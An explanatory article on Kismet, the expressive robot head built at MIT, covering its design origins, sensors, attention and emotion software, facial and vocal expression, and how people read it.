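# Kismet and expressive social robots: how a machine that can only communicate comes to be seen as a social agent

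## What Kismet was and what it could not do

Kismet was a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal, then a doctoral student, built with colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1990s. It had big blue eyes, red rubber lips, pink ears and a childlike voice, and its only task was to exchange looks, expressions and sounds with whoever sat in front of it. Other roboticists had already built machines that interacted with people, some with software "emotions", but Kismet became the best-known early expressive social robot. The main purpose of such a robot is to exchange social signals with people through gaze, face, posture and voice, rather than to fetch or assemble things.

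### From Cog to Kismet

Breazeal came to MIT in 1990 and joined Rodney Brooks, who was building insect-like robots that relied on simple sensors and constant contact with their surroundings. For her master's degree, she worked on one of them, a six-legged robot named Hannibal. Brooks then moved the group on to Cog, a far more ambitious project to build a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms. He hoped it would acquire intelligence roughly as a child does, by interacting with the world and with people.

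Kismet came out of an accident with Cog. In her doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines*, Breazeal (2000) describes a day when the group ran Cog's arm controller and vision system at the same time. The two programs exchanged no information. The arm repeated a reach-and-grasp movement, while the head and eyes turned toward anything that moved. Breazeal wiggled an eraser on the table. The head turned to it, the arm reached and missed, and she wiggled it again. To an onlooker, Cog appeared to be playing grab-the-eraser with her help. According to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, a videotape of the game surprised Brooks because nobody had yet programmed turn-taking into Cog. The turn-taking came from Breazeal, who had fitted her movements to the rhythm of the arm without noticing.

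She concluded that human-like play with a robot took much less machinery than she had assumed, but that Cog had the wrong body for it. She told Discover that nobody was going to treat Cog as an infant, because it was six foot five, with the shoulders of a linebacker and an expressionless face too high up for anyone to get close to. So in the summer of 1997 she took a spare Cog head, lengthened the neck and added a jaw. A special-effects supplier in Los Angeles provided the eyes and advised her to make them big and blue, like those of the baby on Gerber baby food.

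### The infant and the caregiver

Kismet's design rests on the idea from developmental psychology that babies become conversation partners because adults treat them as conversation partners well before they are. Breazeal drew on a group of studies from the 1970s. Kaye studied feeding, in which newborns suck in bursts and mothers tend to jiggle them during the pauses. This alternation is perhaps the earliest form of taking turns. Collis studied infants at around four months, when they start to break off eye contact and look elsewhere. The caregiver assumes the infant is interested in some object, although its gaze does not seem to be on anything in particular. Adults interpret reaching in a similar way. When a baby makes a grasping motion in the rough direction of a toy, the adult assumes the baby wants it and hands it over, so a movement with no clear aim becomes a request. Because adults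 do this consistently, the infant gradually learns how its sounds and gestures affect other people and begins to use them to produce those effects.

Breazeal wanted people to misread a robot in the same generous way, partly for an engineering reason. A robot learning a task must work out which of its perceptions matter, which movements to try, and whether an attempt succeeded. A human teacher can help with all of this by pointing, demonstrating, and smiling or frowning at the result, and people already know how to do this with small children. If a robot could draw that behaviour out of them, they would teach it without needing any training.

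The analogy with infants is weak in one respect, because Kismet does not learn. Adults read more into an infant's behavior than is there. This helps the infant, who is always learning and eventually develops the abilities they attribute to it. A robot that does not learn can prompt the same over-reading, but it never develops those abilities. Breazeal knew this and presented her thesis as groundwork for learning that would come later.

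Breazeal modeled much of Kismet's look on an infant. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt had proposed that certain features trigger nurturing responses in adults across cultures: a head large for the body, eyes large for the face, a high forehead, and lips that suggest sucking. Breazeal gave Kismet these features. She avoided making the robot look human, reasoning that a near-human machine disturbs people, and aimed instead for what animators call believability, where a drawn character convinces an audience without being realistic. A babyish look also lowers people's expectations. They come close to the robot, slow down and simplify what they do, which suits a machine with poor perception.

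### The body

Kismet was about one and a half times the size of an adult human head and had 21 degrees of freedom, meaning 21 separate ways its motors could move its parts. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, divides them into three for the gaze, three for the neck and fifteen for the face. The eyes could turn sideways independently but tilted up and down together. The neck could turn, tilt and crane forward. Each ear and each eyebrow had two degrees of freedom, and each eyelid had one. Four motors raised or lowered the corners of the lips, and one drove the jaw.

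Kismet had four colour cameras. Two wide-view cameras between the eyes were used to find people and toys and estimate their distance. The other two, behind the pupils, had a narrower view with enough detail to pick out a person's eyes. Kismet moved its eyes to aim these cameras, and to the person opposite the movement looked like attention. Kismet received sound from a small wireless microphone that the visitor wore. It also had microphones in its ears, but MIT News' *Team builds 'sociable' robot*, from early 2001, describes using them to locate sounds as still to come. A commercial speech synthesiser produced the voice.

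Fifteen networked computers ran the software that controlled Kismet's head. Breazeal called this software a synthetic nervous system, and it included the emotion system that set the robot's expressions. Speed mattered because a face that reacts two seconds late does not seem to be reacting to anyone. The system processed close to 30 images per second and kept processing delays under half a second.

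### The limits

Kismet had no arms or hands, so it could not grasp, push or carry anything. It had no legs or wheels, so it stayed wherever its builders put it. It could move only its neck and the parts of its head. It could lean a little toward a toy or away from a face that had come too close, but a person had to do anything more, such as bringing the toy nearer.

Kismet did not understand language. The speech software described in the thesis sorted what people said into praise, prohibition, soothing and bids for attention, using tone of voice rather than words. Kismet replied in babble, strings of speech sounds that expressed emotion but had no meaning, even when they rose at the end like a question.

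Kismet's vision worked well only within a fairly narrow zone. If a person stood too far away, their face was too small in the image for the robot to find the eyes. If they leaned in too close, the cameras with a narrow field of view caught only part of the face. The tracking software also could not keep up with quick movements. In conversation, people glance aside when they start to speak and look back when they are ready to listen. Breazeal gave Kismet similar gaze signals to pace an exchange, but the robot could not detect them in the person it was talking to.

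Much of the reporting on whether Kismet could learn or remember anything mixed up what Breazeal had built with what she planned. Her thesis calls learning "the topic of future work", and an early item in Discover likewise reported that the robot was not really learning yet. The article in MIT News describes how Kismet will improve by trial and error, remember its mistakes and apply what it has picked up under new conditions. These were plans, but a hurried reader could easily take them for existing features. American Scientist's 2003 review of Breazeal's 2002 book on the robot found no algorithms for social learning in it, and pointed out that Kismet therefore could not learn to tell one person from another or keep a history of its dealings with them.

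Kismet did carry some things over from moment to moment. Its internal state drifted during an encounter, and if someone repeatedly thrust an object at it, its startled recoil soon gave way to a look of annoyance. This is memory only in the limited sense that earlier events affected its current state, as earlier exertion affects a tired muscle.

The other is an addition to the software from around 2001. *Characterizing and Processing Robot-Directed Speech*, by Varchavskaia, Fitzpatrick and Breazeal, reports on sessions in which thirteen children between five and ten years old talked to Kismet. For these sessions the robot could recognise a handful of set phrases. If a child began with "say" or "can you say", it tried to repeat the sounds that followed, and if the child then answered with something like "yes" or "good robot", it stored the sequence in its vocabulary. A near-repetition by the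 child counted as a correction, and the robot tried again. It recognised speech sounds so poorly that the children usually had to correct it. Everything else it uttered was still random babble. It is therefore slightly wrong to say that this version of Kismet knew no words and learned nothing, but it stored only strings of sounds, which the procedure did not tie to an object or to the child who had taught them. Varshavskaya's *Behavior-Based Early Language Development on a Humanoid Robot* extends the work and reports preliminary results on learning vocal labels and forming concepts, but neither project gave Kismet a memory for people.

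Kismet was in use only briefly. By 2003, work on both Kismet and Cog had stopped, and Breazeal was directing her own robotics group at MIT's Media Laboratory. Both robots ended up in the MIT Museum.

### Somebody there

Kismet could move nothing but its own head and face, could not understand a sentence, and would have responded to a visitor's tenth visit as it did to the first. People still apologised to it when they seemed to have annoyed it, and told it about their day. Breazeal told MIT News that many of them spoke of the robot's "real presence" and found it jarring when she switched it off. This is weak evidence, because the visitors made these remarks to the robot's inventor, who relayed them to her university's news office. Still, she had designed Kismet to elicit this response, and it is puzzling because the visitors could see the machinery. It is unclear what in the robot led them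 to respond as if to someone, and what, if anything, can be inferred about the robot from their response.

Social agency is the capacity to make moves in a social exchange, as a shop assistant does by nodding at a customer, though scholars dispute what exactly it requires. Something has perceived social agency when an observer treats or judges it as a social agent, whether or not it is one. In Discover, Breazeal gives the example of a driver who gets angry at the car for making him late for work, even though he knows it is only a car.

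The driver also shows that people can treat a machine as a social agent without judging it to be one. Breazeal and Scassellati write in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people* that for a robot to interact socially, the human "must believe that the robot has beliefs, desires, and intentions". That is probably too strong, since sincere belief does not seem to be necessary for the behaviour. Breazeal herself started from experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, in which people were polite to computers and afterwards denied having treated them as anything but machines.

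Social presence is the feeling of being together with another social being. Someone on a long phone call with a sister may feel it strongly, even when alone in the room.

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it, such as an adult who breaks a promise. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because a parent can wrong it by neglecting it, but it cannot wrong anybody. Moral patients have moral status, which means that they matter for their own sake and not merely because somebody else cares about them. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog, whatever the neighbour thinks, while scratching the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour.

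Being a social agent, being seen as one and mattering morally therefore don't always occur together. From birth, a newborn matters morally and its parents see it as a partner in conversation, but on the account that Breazeal borrowed from the psychologists, it becomes a real partner only over the following months. The late driver briefly treats the car as a social agent, though it is neither an agent nor a moral patient.

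Kismet is harder to classify, though Breazeal, its designer, claimed less for it than its visitors' behaviour might suggest. She wrote of promoting "the illusion of a socially aware robotic creature" and said she was not claiming that the robot's emotions were equivalent to human ones. She wanted people to see Kismet as a social agent and tested whether they did, but she did not test in her thesis whether it was one, or whether anyone could wrong it.

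## How Kismet turned what it sensed into an emotional state

Breazeal uses words such as fear, sorrow and boredom throughout her account of Kismet's software, and she adopted a convention to limit what she claims by using them. She prints "emotion" in a separate typeface when it refers to a particular set of computational processes in the program, and puts it in quotation marks when she is drawing an analogy with emotions in animals or people. Neither usage commits her to the view that Kismet felt anything.

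Breazeal knew the vocabulary was odd, and asks in the acknowledgements of her thesis, "Who would ever give a robot 'emotions' or 'drives'?" She used it to address a practical problem. Kismet received many signals at once from its cameras, its microphone and its own internal state, and its software had to turn them all into a single response. She modelled her solution on the work of the ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz, who had described how internal needs combine with outside triggers to set off an animal's behaviour.

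### Choosing what to look at

Kismet's computers could not analyse every part of every camera image in detail, so an attention system first picked out a part worth analysing. Breazeal, Edsinger and colleagues (2000), in *Active Vision for Sociable Robots*, adapted this system from a model of human visual search by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe. The software made three maps of the scene, each with high values where one kind of feature appeared. The colour map picked out saturated colours. For the motion map, the software subtracted each frame from the next and kept the differences above a threshold. The skin-tone map marked pixels whose balance of red, green and blue could belong to skin. A pixel failed, for instance, if its red value was less than 1.1 times its green value. The filter let through only 4.7 per cent of all possible colours, but these included the colours of cream walls, wooden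 doors and a pink cup.

The software multiplied each map by a weight, called a gain, and combined the results. Kismet usually looked at the place with the highest total. The skin-tone gain rose while the robot was searching for people and fell while it was avoiding them, and the colour gain did the same for toys. In one demonstration, a face and a brightly coloured block were both in view. With the skin-tone gain raised, Kismet spent 86 per cent of the time looking at the face, although the block took up far more of the image. With the colour gain raised instead, it spent 72 per cent of the time looking at the block. These were single short runs, so the exact percentages mean little, but the shift is large.

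A robot that always looked at the highest total would stare at one thing indefinitely. Habituation prevented this. An earlier version of the system, which used a face detector instead of the skin-tone map, had a simple formula for it. According to *A context-dependent attention system for a social robot*, the software added a fourth map, a smooth bump over the centre of the view, with this weight:

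weight = 10 × max(−1, 1 − t/5)

Here t is the number of seconds since the eyes last moved. Just after a movement the weight is +10, which favours whatever Kismet is looking at and keeps the gaze steady. The weight falls to zero after five seconds and to −10 after ten, which counts against the object in the centre. Eventually another object has a higher total, the eyes jump to it, and t returns to zero. When its goal was to seek people, Kismet spent about 80 per cent of one run looking at a face and glanced at a toy in between. When its goal was to avoid people, it spent 5 per cent of the time looking at the face.

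The same version ignored motion for about 600 milliseconds after every eye movement, because when a camera turns, the entire scene appears to move.

Breazeal and colleagues also tested whether people could steer the later system. They asked three newcomers to draw Kismet's gaze to various targets, including a stuffed dinosaur, a toy cow and the person's own hand. This took 5.8 seconds on average. People shook the object or brought it close to the robot's face, as one would with a baby, and this also raised the object's value on the maps. The participants counted it as a success only when Kismet's eyes began to follow the object smoothly, not when they first turned quickly.

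Attention mattered for the emotion system because Kismet's drives and behaviours responded to whatever the attention system selected. Slower programs, such as the search for a pair of eyes, also ran only on the selected region.

### Hearing the tone of voice

Kismet processed speech differently. To sort it by tone, Breazeal's group relied on research by the psychologist Anne Fernald, who had found that mothers speaking different languages use similar pitch patterns when they talk to babies. In praise, the pitch rises and falls in an exaggerated way. Prohibitions are low, loud and clipped, soothing speech falls in pitch, and a bid for attention typically rises. Breazeal (2002), in *Building Robots with Presence*, gives a typical phrase for each: "That's a good bo-o-y!", "No no baby", "Oh, honey" and "Can you get it?"

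*Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes a program that sorted speech into these four types and a fifth, neutral. Even human listeners have trouble recognising a speaker's intention from the tone of ordinary adult speech alone, so Breazeal and Aryananda counted on Kismet's babyish looks to make people exaggerate their tone.

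To train the program, they recorded 726 utterances in the five tones from two women who often worked with Kismet. For each utterance, the program calculated features such as average pitch and how much the loudness varied. It represented each tone by a Gaussian mixture model, a group of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and assigned a new utterance to the tone whose clusters fitted it best. A first attempt to separate all five tones in one step was right at most about 79 per cent of the time. It had particular trouble with praise and attention bids, which are both high-pitched and loud.

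They therefore split the task into stages:

1. The program separated soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything louder, with about 94 per cent accuracy.
2. Among the quiet utterances, it used features such as a downward slope in pitch to tell soothing from neutral speech. Among the loud ones, it separated prohibitions and loud neutral speech from a combined group of praise and attention bids.
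3. It divided that last group by looking for a marked rise in pitch followed by a fall, which suggests praise. This was the weakest step, at about 70 per cent.

On 371 new utterances from the same two women, the complete program was right 82 per cent of the time. It recognised 78 of 80 prohibitions, 64 of 84 utterances of praise, 55 of 68 soothing utterances, 52 of 62 neutral ones and 55 of 77 attention bids. The last figure is 71 per cent, although the paper gives it as 74. Most mistakes were fairly harmless, such as taking praise for an attention bid or soothing for neutral speech. The program never confused praise with prohibition, which would have been the worst error for a robot meant to learn from feedback.

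Breazeal and Aryananda then tried the program on five women aged 23 to 54, one of whom already knew the robot well. Between them they spoke English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. An observer labelled 266 of their utterances and rated how strongly each expressed its intent. Among the most strongly expressed utterances, the program recognised 20 of 23 prohibitions but only 8 of 20 attention bids. Among the weakest, it recognised 6 of 20 prohibitions and 1 of 14 utterances of praise. The robot's name caused some of the errors, because people calling for attention tended to say "Kismet" with a rise and fall in pitch, which the program classed as praise. The 82 per cent figure therefore applies to two familiar voices, and a newcomer had to speak with a lot of feeling to come close to it. The program was also specific to women's voices.

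Speech processing was also slower than the vision system. The result came about half a second after the person stopped speaking, and the emotional response took another one to two seconds. Breazeal and Aryananda report that people did not seem to mind, probably because they usually said two or three short things in a row, and the robot was reacting to the first by the time they finished the last.

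### The three drives

The same face or voice could affect Kismet differently at different times, and much of the difference came from its drives. A drive was a number that drifted away from its balanced range unless the right stimulus arrived at the right intensity. Breazeal compares it to hunger, which grows until an animal eats. Kismet had a social drive for people, a stimulation drive for toys and other objects, and a fatigue drive for rest.

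Kismet's social drive stayed balanced only while a person was present and reasonably calm. If nobody came, the drive climbed into an under-stimulated range, which Breazeal describes as "lonely", and the software favoured behaviour that might bring a face into view. If somebody moved about too much or pushed their face too close, the drive moved in the opposite direction, into an overwhelmed range, and the software favoured avoiding them. The stimulation drive worked the same way with toys, so a caregiver could upset either drive by doing too little or too much.

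The fatigue drive was there to shut out the world. It built up while Kismet was awake, and past a certain level the robot closed down and "slept". During sleep all three drives returned to balance, so the robot could recover by itself even if nothing around it could help.

Kismet's software served one drive at a time, either the social drive or the stimulation drive. *A context-dependent attention system for a social robot* describes how two behaviours, one for satisfying each drive, competed for control. The winner activated more specific behaviours for seeking, engaging or avoiding, and these changed the attention gains. A long time without company could therefore change where Kismet looked, and what it looked at in turn affected the drive.

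Breazeal set the balanced ranges so that Kismet would be alert and mildly positive when a person played with it at a pace suited to learning. Kismet did not learn, so the benefit remained hypothetical. The ranges still affected the person, who found out from the robot's reactions when they were too close or too fast.

### Releasers and their tags

In the next step, small processes called releasers each became active when a particular combination of perceptual and internal conditions held. The term comes from ethology, where a releaser is a stimulus that sets off a fixed response. The red belly of a male stickleback, for example, provokes attacks from rival males.

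If someone holds up a toy while the stimulation drive has priority, and the toy is neither too close nor moving too fast, it activates the desired-toy releaser. If the social drive has priority, the same toy activates the undesired-toy releaser, however well the person presents it. If the person shakes the toy right in front of the robot's face, its closeness and speed activate the threatening-toy releaser.

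Kismet interpreted the same input differently depending on context. When it was searching for people, the lack of a face counted at first as a missing stimulus and, after a while, as a prolonged absence. When it was escaping from somebody, the lack of a face meant that the escape had worked, and the releaser for this had a rewarding effect. Soothing speech counted as soothing only if the robot was already distressed. Otherwise, the 2003 paper treats it as neutral speech, and Breazeal and Aryananda treat it as encouragement.

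Breazeal describes the releasers as holding the robot's "current set of beliefs" about itself and its surroundings. "Beliefs" is a generous word, since the threatening-toy releaser checked a few measurements against a threshold and, by her description, nothing in it represented what would happen if the toy hit the robot.

Each active releaser then received three tags, an idea she took from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that people's brains mark options with bodily feelings. The tags were numbers from −1250 to +1250:

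- Arousal was how much the event should stir the robot up or calm it down.
- Valence was how favourable or unfavourable the event was.
- Stance was whether the event called for approaching or withdrawing.

Together the three numbers gave a point in what Breazeal calls affect space. For the threatening toy they were 1200, −1000 and −1000, which means very arousing, very unfavourable and strongly to be avoided. She gives exact numbers for this case and describes most of the others in words:

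| Active releaser | Arousal | Valence | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening toy | 1200 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Praise | medium high | strongly positive | approach |
| Prohibition | low | strongly negative | withdraw |
| Soothing speech | low | moderately positive | neutral |
| Attention bid | high | neutral | approach |
| Drive in balance | medium | positive | not given |
| Drive under-stimulated | low | negative | not given |
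| Drive overwhelmed | high | negative | not given |

The tags reduced things as different as a scolding, a toy and an hour without company to three numbers each, so that the software could combine them. Some tags also changed over time. When Kismet kept failing to achieve a goal, the frustration releaser began with negative valence and a withdrawing stance. The stance then slowly moved toward approach, bringing the robot closer to anger the longer the failure lasted.

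### How one emotion won

Nine emotion processes competed for control: joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm. Each had its own region of affect space and its own filter, which Breazeal calls an elicitor. The elicitor checked arousal, valence and stance tags separately and passed only those that matched its emotion. A strongly negative valence, for example, passed the filters for sorrow, fear, anger and disgust.

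The elicitor then averaged the values it had let through and calculated how far the average lay inside its emotion's region. It adjusted for the region's size so that emotions with large regions would not win too easily. If no suitable value had arrived for one of the three dimensions, the elicitor's level was zero.

The shaken toy led to fear because fear was the only emotion that matched the toy's high arousal, negative valence and withdrawing stance. Sorrow matched the valence and stance but not the arousal, and surprise matched the arousal and stance but not the valence. Anger matched the arousal and valence, but it required a stance of approach, since an angry animal attacks rather than fleeing as a frightened one does.

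An earlier version had no such filtering and averaged all the incoming tags together. This failed when a threatening toy appeared while Kismet was tired. The fatigue drive contributed low arousal, while the toy contributed high arousal and strongly negative valence. The average was neutral arousal and slightly negative valence, which was not enough to trigger fear, so the robot did not protect itself.

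Some invented figures illustrate the problem. If fatigue contributes −1200 for arousal and 0 for valence, averaging these with the toy's 1200 and −1000 gives an arousal of 0 and a valence of −500, which describes a robot in a slightly bad mood. Under the later scheme, fear's elicitor discards the −1200, because low arousal does not fit fear, and keeps the 1200. The software still takes an average, but only after each emotion's elicitor has filtered out the contributions that do not fit that emotion.

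Breazeal also considered wiring certain releasers directly to certain emotions, so that a threat would always produce fear. She rejected this because the same drive should contribute to interest, sorrow or fear depending on which range it is in, and a fixed connection does not obviously allow for that.

The elicitor's level was one of four terms that determined how active each emotion was:

activation = elicitor level + bias + persistence − decay

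The bias was a constant that made a particular emotion easier or harder to trigger. Persistence added to the activation of an emotion that was already active, which kept the robot from switching rapidly between two nearly equal states. Decay returned an active emotion to its bias level within seconds. Activation always stayed between zero and a fixed maximum.

The emotion with the highest activation took control, and the others had no effect. Because of the persistence term, a person who had praised Kismet for a long time had to speak sharply more than once to turn it from happy to sad. Breazeal and Aryananda thought this made Kismet more natural, since people expect moods to shift gradually.

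The winning emotion had to pass one threshold before Kismet expressed it and a higher one before it changed the robot's behaviour. As the person shakes the toy, the activation of fear passes the lower threshold first, and Kismet shows a fearful expression, which the software computes from the same three numbers. If the person keeps going, the activation passes the higher threshold, and Kismet closes its eyes and turns its head away. The delay gives the person a moment to see that the toy is too close and pull it back. If they do, the fear fades within seconds, and they may never see the robot turn away.

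Breazeal staged the response this way for the person watching. A robot that only needed to protect itself would gain little from making a face first. But an expression protected Kismet better, because the robot could not leave and the person could easily move the toy.

Kismet lived among friendly people and spent most of its time content or interested. In those states its behaviour system chose what it did, and its emotions took over mainly when it was getting too little or too much attention. Breazeal compares Kismet with Cathexis, an earlier emotion system by Juan Velásquez, in which emotional responses produced the vast majority of a robot's behaviour and helped it avoid danger and find "food". Cathexis also had no method for generating expressions.

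### What Breazeal set by hand

Some parts of the system were learned from data. The speech program learned its categories from recordings, the skin-tone filter's weights came from images captured by Kismet's own cameras, and the eye detector included a small neural network that the group had trained beforehand.

Breazeal writes that the emotion system's releasers, by contrast, were hand-crafted and that the designer specified the tags, either as constants or as values that changed steadily over time. In choosing the tags, the designer considered how intense a stimulus was, whether it served the robot's current goal, and whether it marked progress or delay. A few stimuli, such as praise and scolding, had a fixed character. Breazeal set the biases, persistence and decay terms, maximum levels and thresholds "empirically", which presumably means she adjusted them until Kismet behaved sensibly.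 She chose the filtering scheme because it gave "the most appropriate behavior" of those she had tried.

Breazeal, not the software, decided that a toy shaken in Kismet's face was bad, and she assigned it a value of −1000. She chose such values partly to keep the robot safe and partly to make its reactions resemble those of living things, so that people would find them plausible. A visitor who saw Kismet shrink from the toy and immediately understood why it was "frightened" was therefore right about the cause, but Breazeal had chosen that cause because visitors would expect it.

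## How Kismet showed its state, and how well people read it

When one of Kismet's emotion processes won control, it sent its values for arousal, valence and stance to the programs that moved the face and body. The face could blend these three values into a continuous range of expressions, while the voice had only seven fixed tones. Breazeal wanted strangers to be able to read the result without training, and used questionnaires to test whether they could.

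### From three numbers to a face

Breazeal first designed nine basis postures, each a set of positions for most or all of the motors in Kismet's face. Six of them sit at the ends of the three dimensions of affect space. Kismet looks surprised at high arousal and tired at low arousal. It looks content at positive valence and unhappy at negative valence. An open, approaching stance makes it look accepting, and a closed, withdrawing stance makes it look stern.

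Blends of these six could produce mild unpleasant expressions such as distress, but not the distinctive mouths of rage, terror and strong disgust, so Breazeal added three specialised postures: a snarl for anger, a grimace for fear and a lopsided lip curl for disgust.

The software mixed the nine postures by weighted interpolation, which means that it added them together in proportions set by the current state:

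net posture = arousal part + valence part + stance part

arousal part = α × High + (1 − α) × Low

valence part = β × Positive + (1 − β) × Negative

stance part = F + (1 − δ) × [γ × Open + (1 − γ) × Closed]

F = f₁ × Anger + f₂ × Fear + f₃ × Disgust

δ = f₁ + f₂ + f₃

The capitalised words stand for the nine basis postures. The weights α, β and γ run from 0 to 1 and measure how close the current arousal, valence and stance are to the upper end of their ranges. F is the combined contribution of the three specialised postures. Each has its own point in affect space, and its weight (f₁, f₂ or f₃) is 1 when the robot's state is at that point. The weight falls linearly with distance and reaches zero within a fairly small radius, so the three regions never overlap. The sum of the three weights, δ, determines how far a specialised posture replaces the ordinary mix of Open and Closed.

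Suppose Kismet is mildly pleased, with an arousal of 0, a valence of 500 and a stance of 250. Breazeal does not spell out how the software converted these values, which run from −1250 to +1250, into weights between 0 and 1. This example assumes a linear rescaling, in which one adds 1250 and divides by 2500. That gives α = 0.5, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.6. If the state is also too far from anger, fear and disgust for those postures to count, δ and F are zero, and the face is:

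0.5 × High + 0.5 × Low + 0.7 × Positive + 0.3 × Negative + 0.6 × Open + 0.4 × Closed

These weights add up to 3, so the sum makes most sense if each posture is a set of movements away from a neutral face. Suppose that Positive raises the corners of the lips by 10 units, Negative lowers them by 10, and the other postures don't move them. The corners then rise by 7 − 3 = 4 units, which makes a slight smile. If High and Low move the ears by equal amounts in opposite directions, they cancel out and the ears stay level. Open slightly outweighs Closed, so the eyebrows arc outward a little and Kismet looks faintly eager.

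When someone shakes a toy in Kismet's face, arousal is 1200 and valence and stance are both −1000, which brings in the specialised postures. If this state is close enough to the fear posture for f₂ to be 0.8, the stance part becomes 0.8 × Fear + 0.2 × (0.1 × Open + 0.9 × Closed), and the grimace mostly replaces the stern look.

Most expressive robots of the time switched between fixed faces, such as one happy face and one sad face. Kismet could show a small smile or a wide grin, and its face was never quite still because the three numbers kept changing. Breazeal also borrowed rules from animators, who show an audience one thing at a time and hold it long enough to be read. Kismet therefore kept each expression for at least several seconds before it began to fade.

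### Why two dimensions were not enough

The psychologist James Russell arranged facial expressions along two dimensions, arousal and pleasantness. Anger and fear are close together in this arrangement because both are unpleasant and highly aroused. Breazeal found this a practical problem, because a small error could make Kismet show one instead of the other, and the two call for opposite behaviour. With stance as a third dimension, an angry state with the same arousal and valence as the shaken toy but a stance of +1000 would be 2000 units away from it, rather than at the same point.

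Stance also allowed for expressions that had no obvious place on Russell's map, such as disgust or a sly grin, which is pleasant but reserved. Kismet produced the grin by combining positive valence with a closed stance, which resulted in a smile with knitted brows, narrowed eyes and folded-back ears.

Breazeal points to a similar scheme by the psychologists Craig Smith and Heather Scott, with dimensions that include pleasantness, attention and a sense of personal control. Control corresponds only roughly to stance, her third dimension, which she added because the robot needed it. She does not claim that people's emotions have exactly her three dimensions.

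### Posture and gaze

Kismet's neck also showed its state. The robot sat up with its chin slightly raised when highly aroused and slouched when its arousal was low. It leaned forward when its stance was open and shrank back when its stance was closed. Valence didn't affect posture, so only the face and voice could distinguish pleasant from unpleasant excitement. These shifts in posture appeared only when an emotion was strongly active, whereas the facial expression was always present. Kismet held the posture long enough for a person to notice it, then let it go.

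Breazeal also made the speed and acceleration of Kismet's ordinary neck and eye movements depend on its arousal, so the robot darted toward a toy when excited and turned sluggishly when tired.

A visitor could use Kismet's gaze to work out what an expression was about. A frightened face turned toward a toy suggested that the toy was the cause. Kismet could also look at something unpleasant while turning its face away in disgust. Its builders modelled its eye movements on human ones, including the quick jumps between targets and the smooth tracking of moving objects.

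Some displays combined all of these in a fixed routine. To call over someone too far away, Kismet kept its eyes on the person, leaned forward, waggled its ears noisily and babbled in an excited tone. It then leaned back with raised brows and waited. If nobody came, it relaxed its face, looked elsewhere and eventually began again.

### Giving nonsense an emotional tone

The software made up Kismet's babble at random. Each utterance had one to five invented words of one to three syllables, assembled from 18 vowel sounds and 26 consonants. Kismet's emotional state influenced the length of the vowels, which were longer when arousal was low, and the punctuation at the end, which changed the final pitch. Breazeal regarded this method as a placeholder for a system that would one day adjust its sounds to what it heard.

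Most of the emotion came from the settings of Kismet's speech synthesiser, DECtalk. Breazeal (2001), in *Emotive Qualities in Robot Speech*, describes how she adapted a method by Janet Cahn, who had earlier built a program to make DECtalk sound emotional. Each tone had fixed scores from −10 to +10 for fifteen features of the voice, with 0 as neutral. Three of them show the general pattern:

| Tone | Average pitch | Pitch range | Speech rate |
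|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −10 | 10 | 4 |
| Disgust | −10 | 5 | −8 |
| Fear | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Happiness | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Sadness | −7 | −10 | −6 |
| Surprise | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The program then converted the scores into synthesiser settings. Sadness has a score of −7 for average pitch, which is 15 per cent of the way up the scale. Kismet's neutral pitch was 306 hertz, at 51 per cent of the way up, and its lowest setting was 260 hertz. For scores below neutral, the formula doubles the distance from neutral and multiplies it by the gap between the neutral and lowest settings:

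306 + 2 × (0.15 − 0.51) × (306 − 260) ≈ 273 hertz

Breazeal measured three English phrases in the sad voice and found an average pitch of 277 hertz, close to this target. Pitch varied by only about 25 hertz within a sad phrase, compared with 315 hertz within a fearful one, and the fearful versions took less than two-thirds as long to say.

Breazeal did not always model Kismet's voice on human speech. Angry people generally speak at a higher pitch than usual, but she gave Kismet's anger a low pitch because it sounded more forbidding. She reports that listeners then recognised the anger much more often.

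To test the voice, she played recordings of English sentences to nine people affiliated with MIT, who chose among six emotion words. They recognised every tone except fear well above chance, and most often mistook fear for surprise. The confusion is understandable, since the table shows that both voices are high, fast and wide-ranging. She later made the fearful voice quieter and raspier, and gave the surprised one a sharper rise on the last stressed syllable. Kismet never spoke English sentences during its encounters, and the main test did not directly measure how well people judge babble, though listeners in an earlier version said they found it just as easy to judge.

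Kismet's face moved as it spoke. Its lips followed the speech sounds, and on louder syllables its eyes widened and its ears dipped. In an angry state its ears and eyelids twitched quickly, and in a sad state they drooped and moved slowly.

### Naming the expressions

In the main test of Kismet's face, Breazeal showed seventeen people seven colour photographs of the robot, each with a different expression. Twelve of the people were children, most of them aged twelve. None of the adults had seen the robot before, but some of the children had read about it in a magazine. For each picture they chose one of ten words: accepting, anger, bored, disgust, fear, joy, interest, sorrow, stern or surprise. A random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time.

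She then showed seven short videos of Kismet's face and posture to six children and one woman. This time, interest replaced the stern expression, and the viewers had seven words to choose from, so a random guess would be right 14 per cent of the time.

| Expression | Correct, photographs | Main error | Correct, videos | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 76.5% | joy | 86% | joy |
| Disgust | 70.6% | anger | 86% | sorrow |
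| Fear | 47.1% | joy, surprise | 86% | surprise |
| Joy | 82.4% | accepting | 57% | interest |
| Sorrow | 83.4% | fear | 86% | anger |
| Surprise | 82.4% | joy | 71% | fear |
| Stern | 53.8% | anger, sorrow | not shown | – |
| Interest | not shown | – | 71% | surprise |
| Mean | 70.9% | | 77.6% | |

A couple of the photograph figures look slightly wrong, though not by enough to change the result much. The percentages for the stern face fit thirteen answers rather than seventeen, and the figure for sorrow should probably be 82.4%, which is fourteen out of seventeen.

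Fear was the hardest expression to recognise in a photograph. Eight people named it correctly, three called it joy and another three surprise. Breazeal blamed the joy answers on a mechanical flaw that turned the ends of Kismet's lips up slightly where they joined the motors, giving the grimace a hint of a smile. The raised brows, wide eyes and lifted ears probably explain the surprise answers. In the videos, people tended to confuse expressions that shared a movement, such as fear and surprise, which both involved a quick backward jerk.

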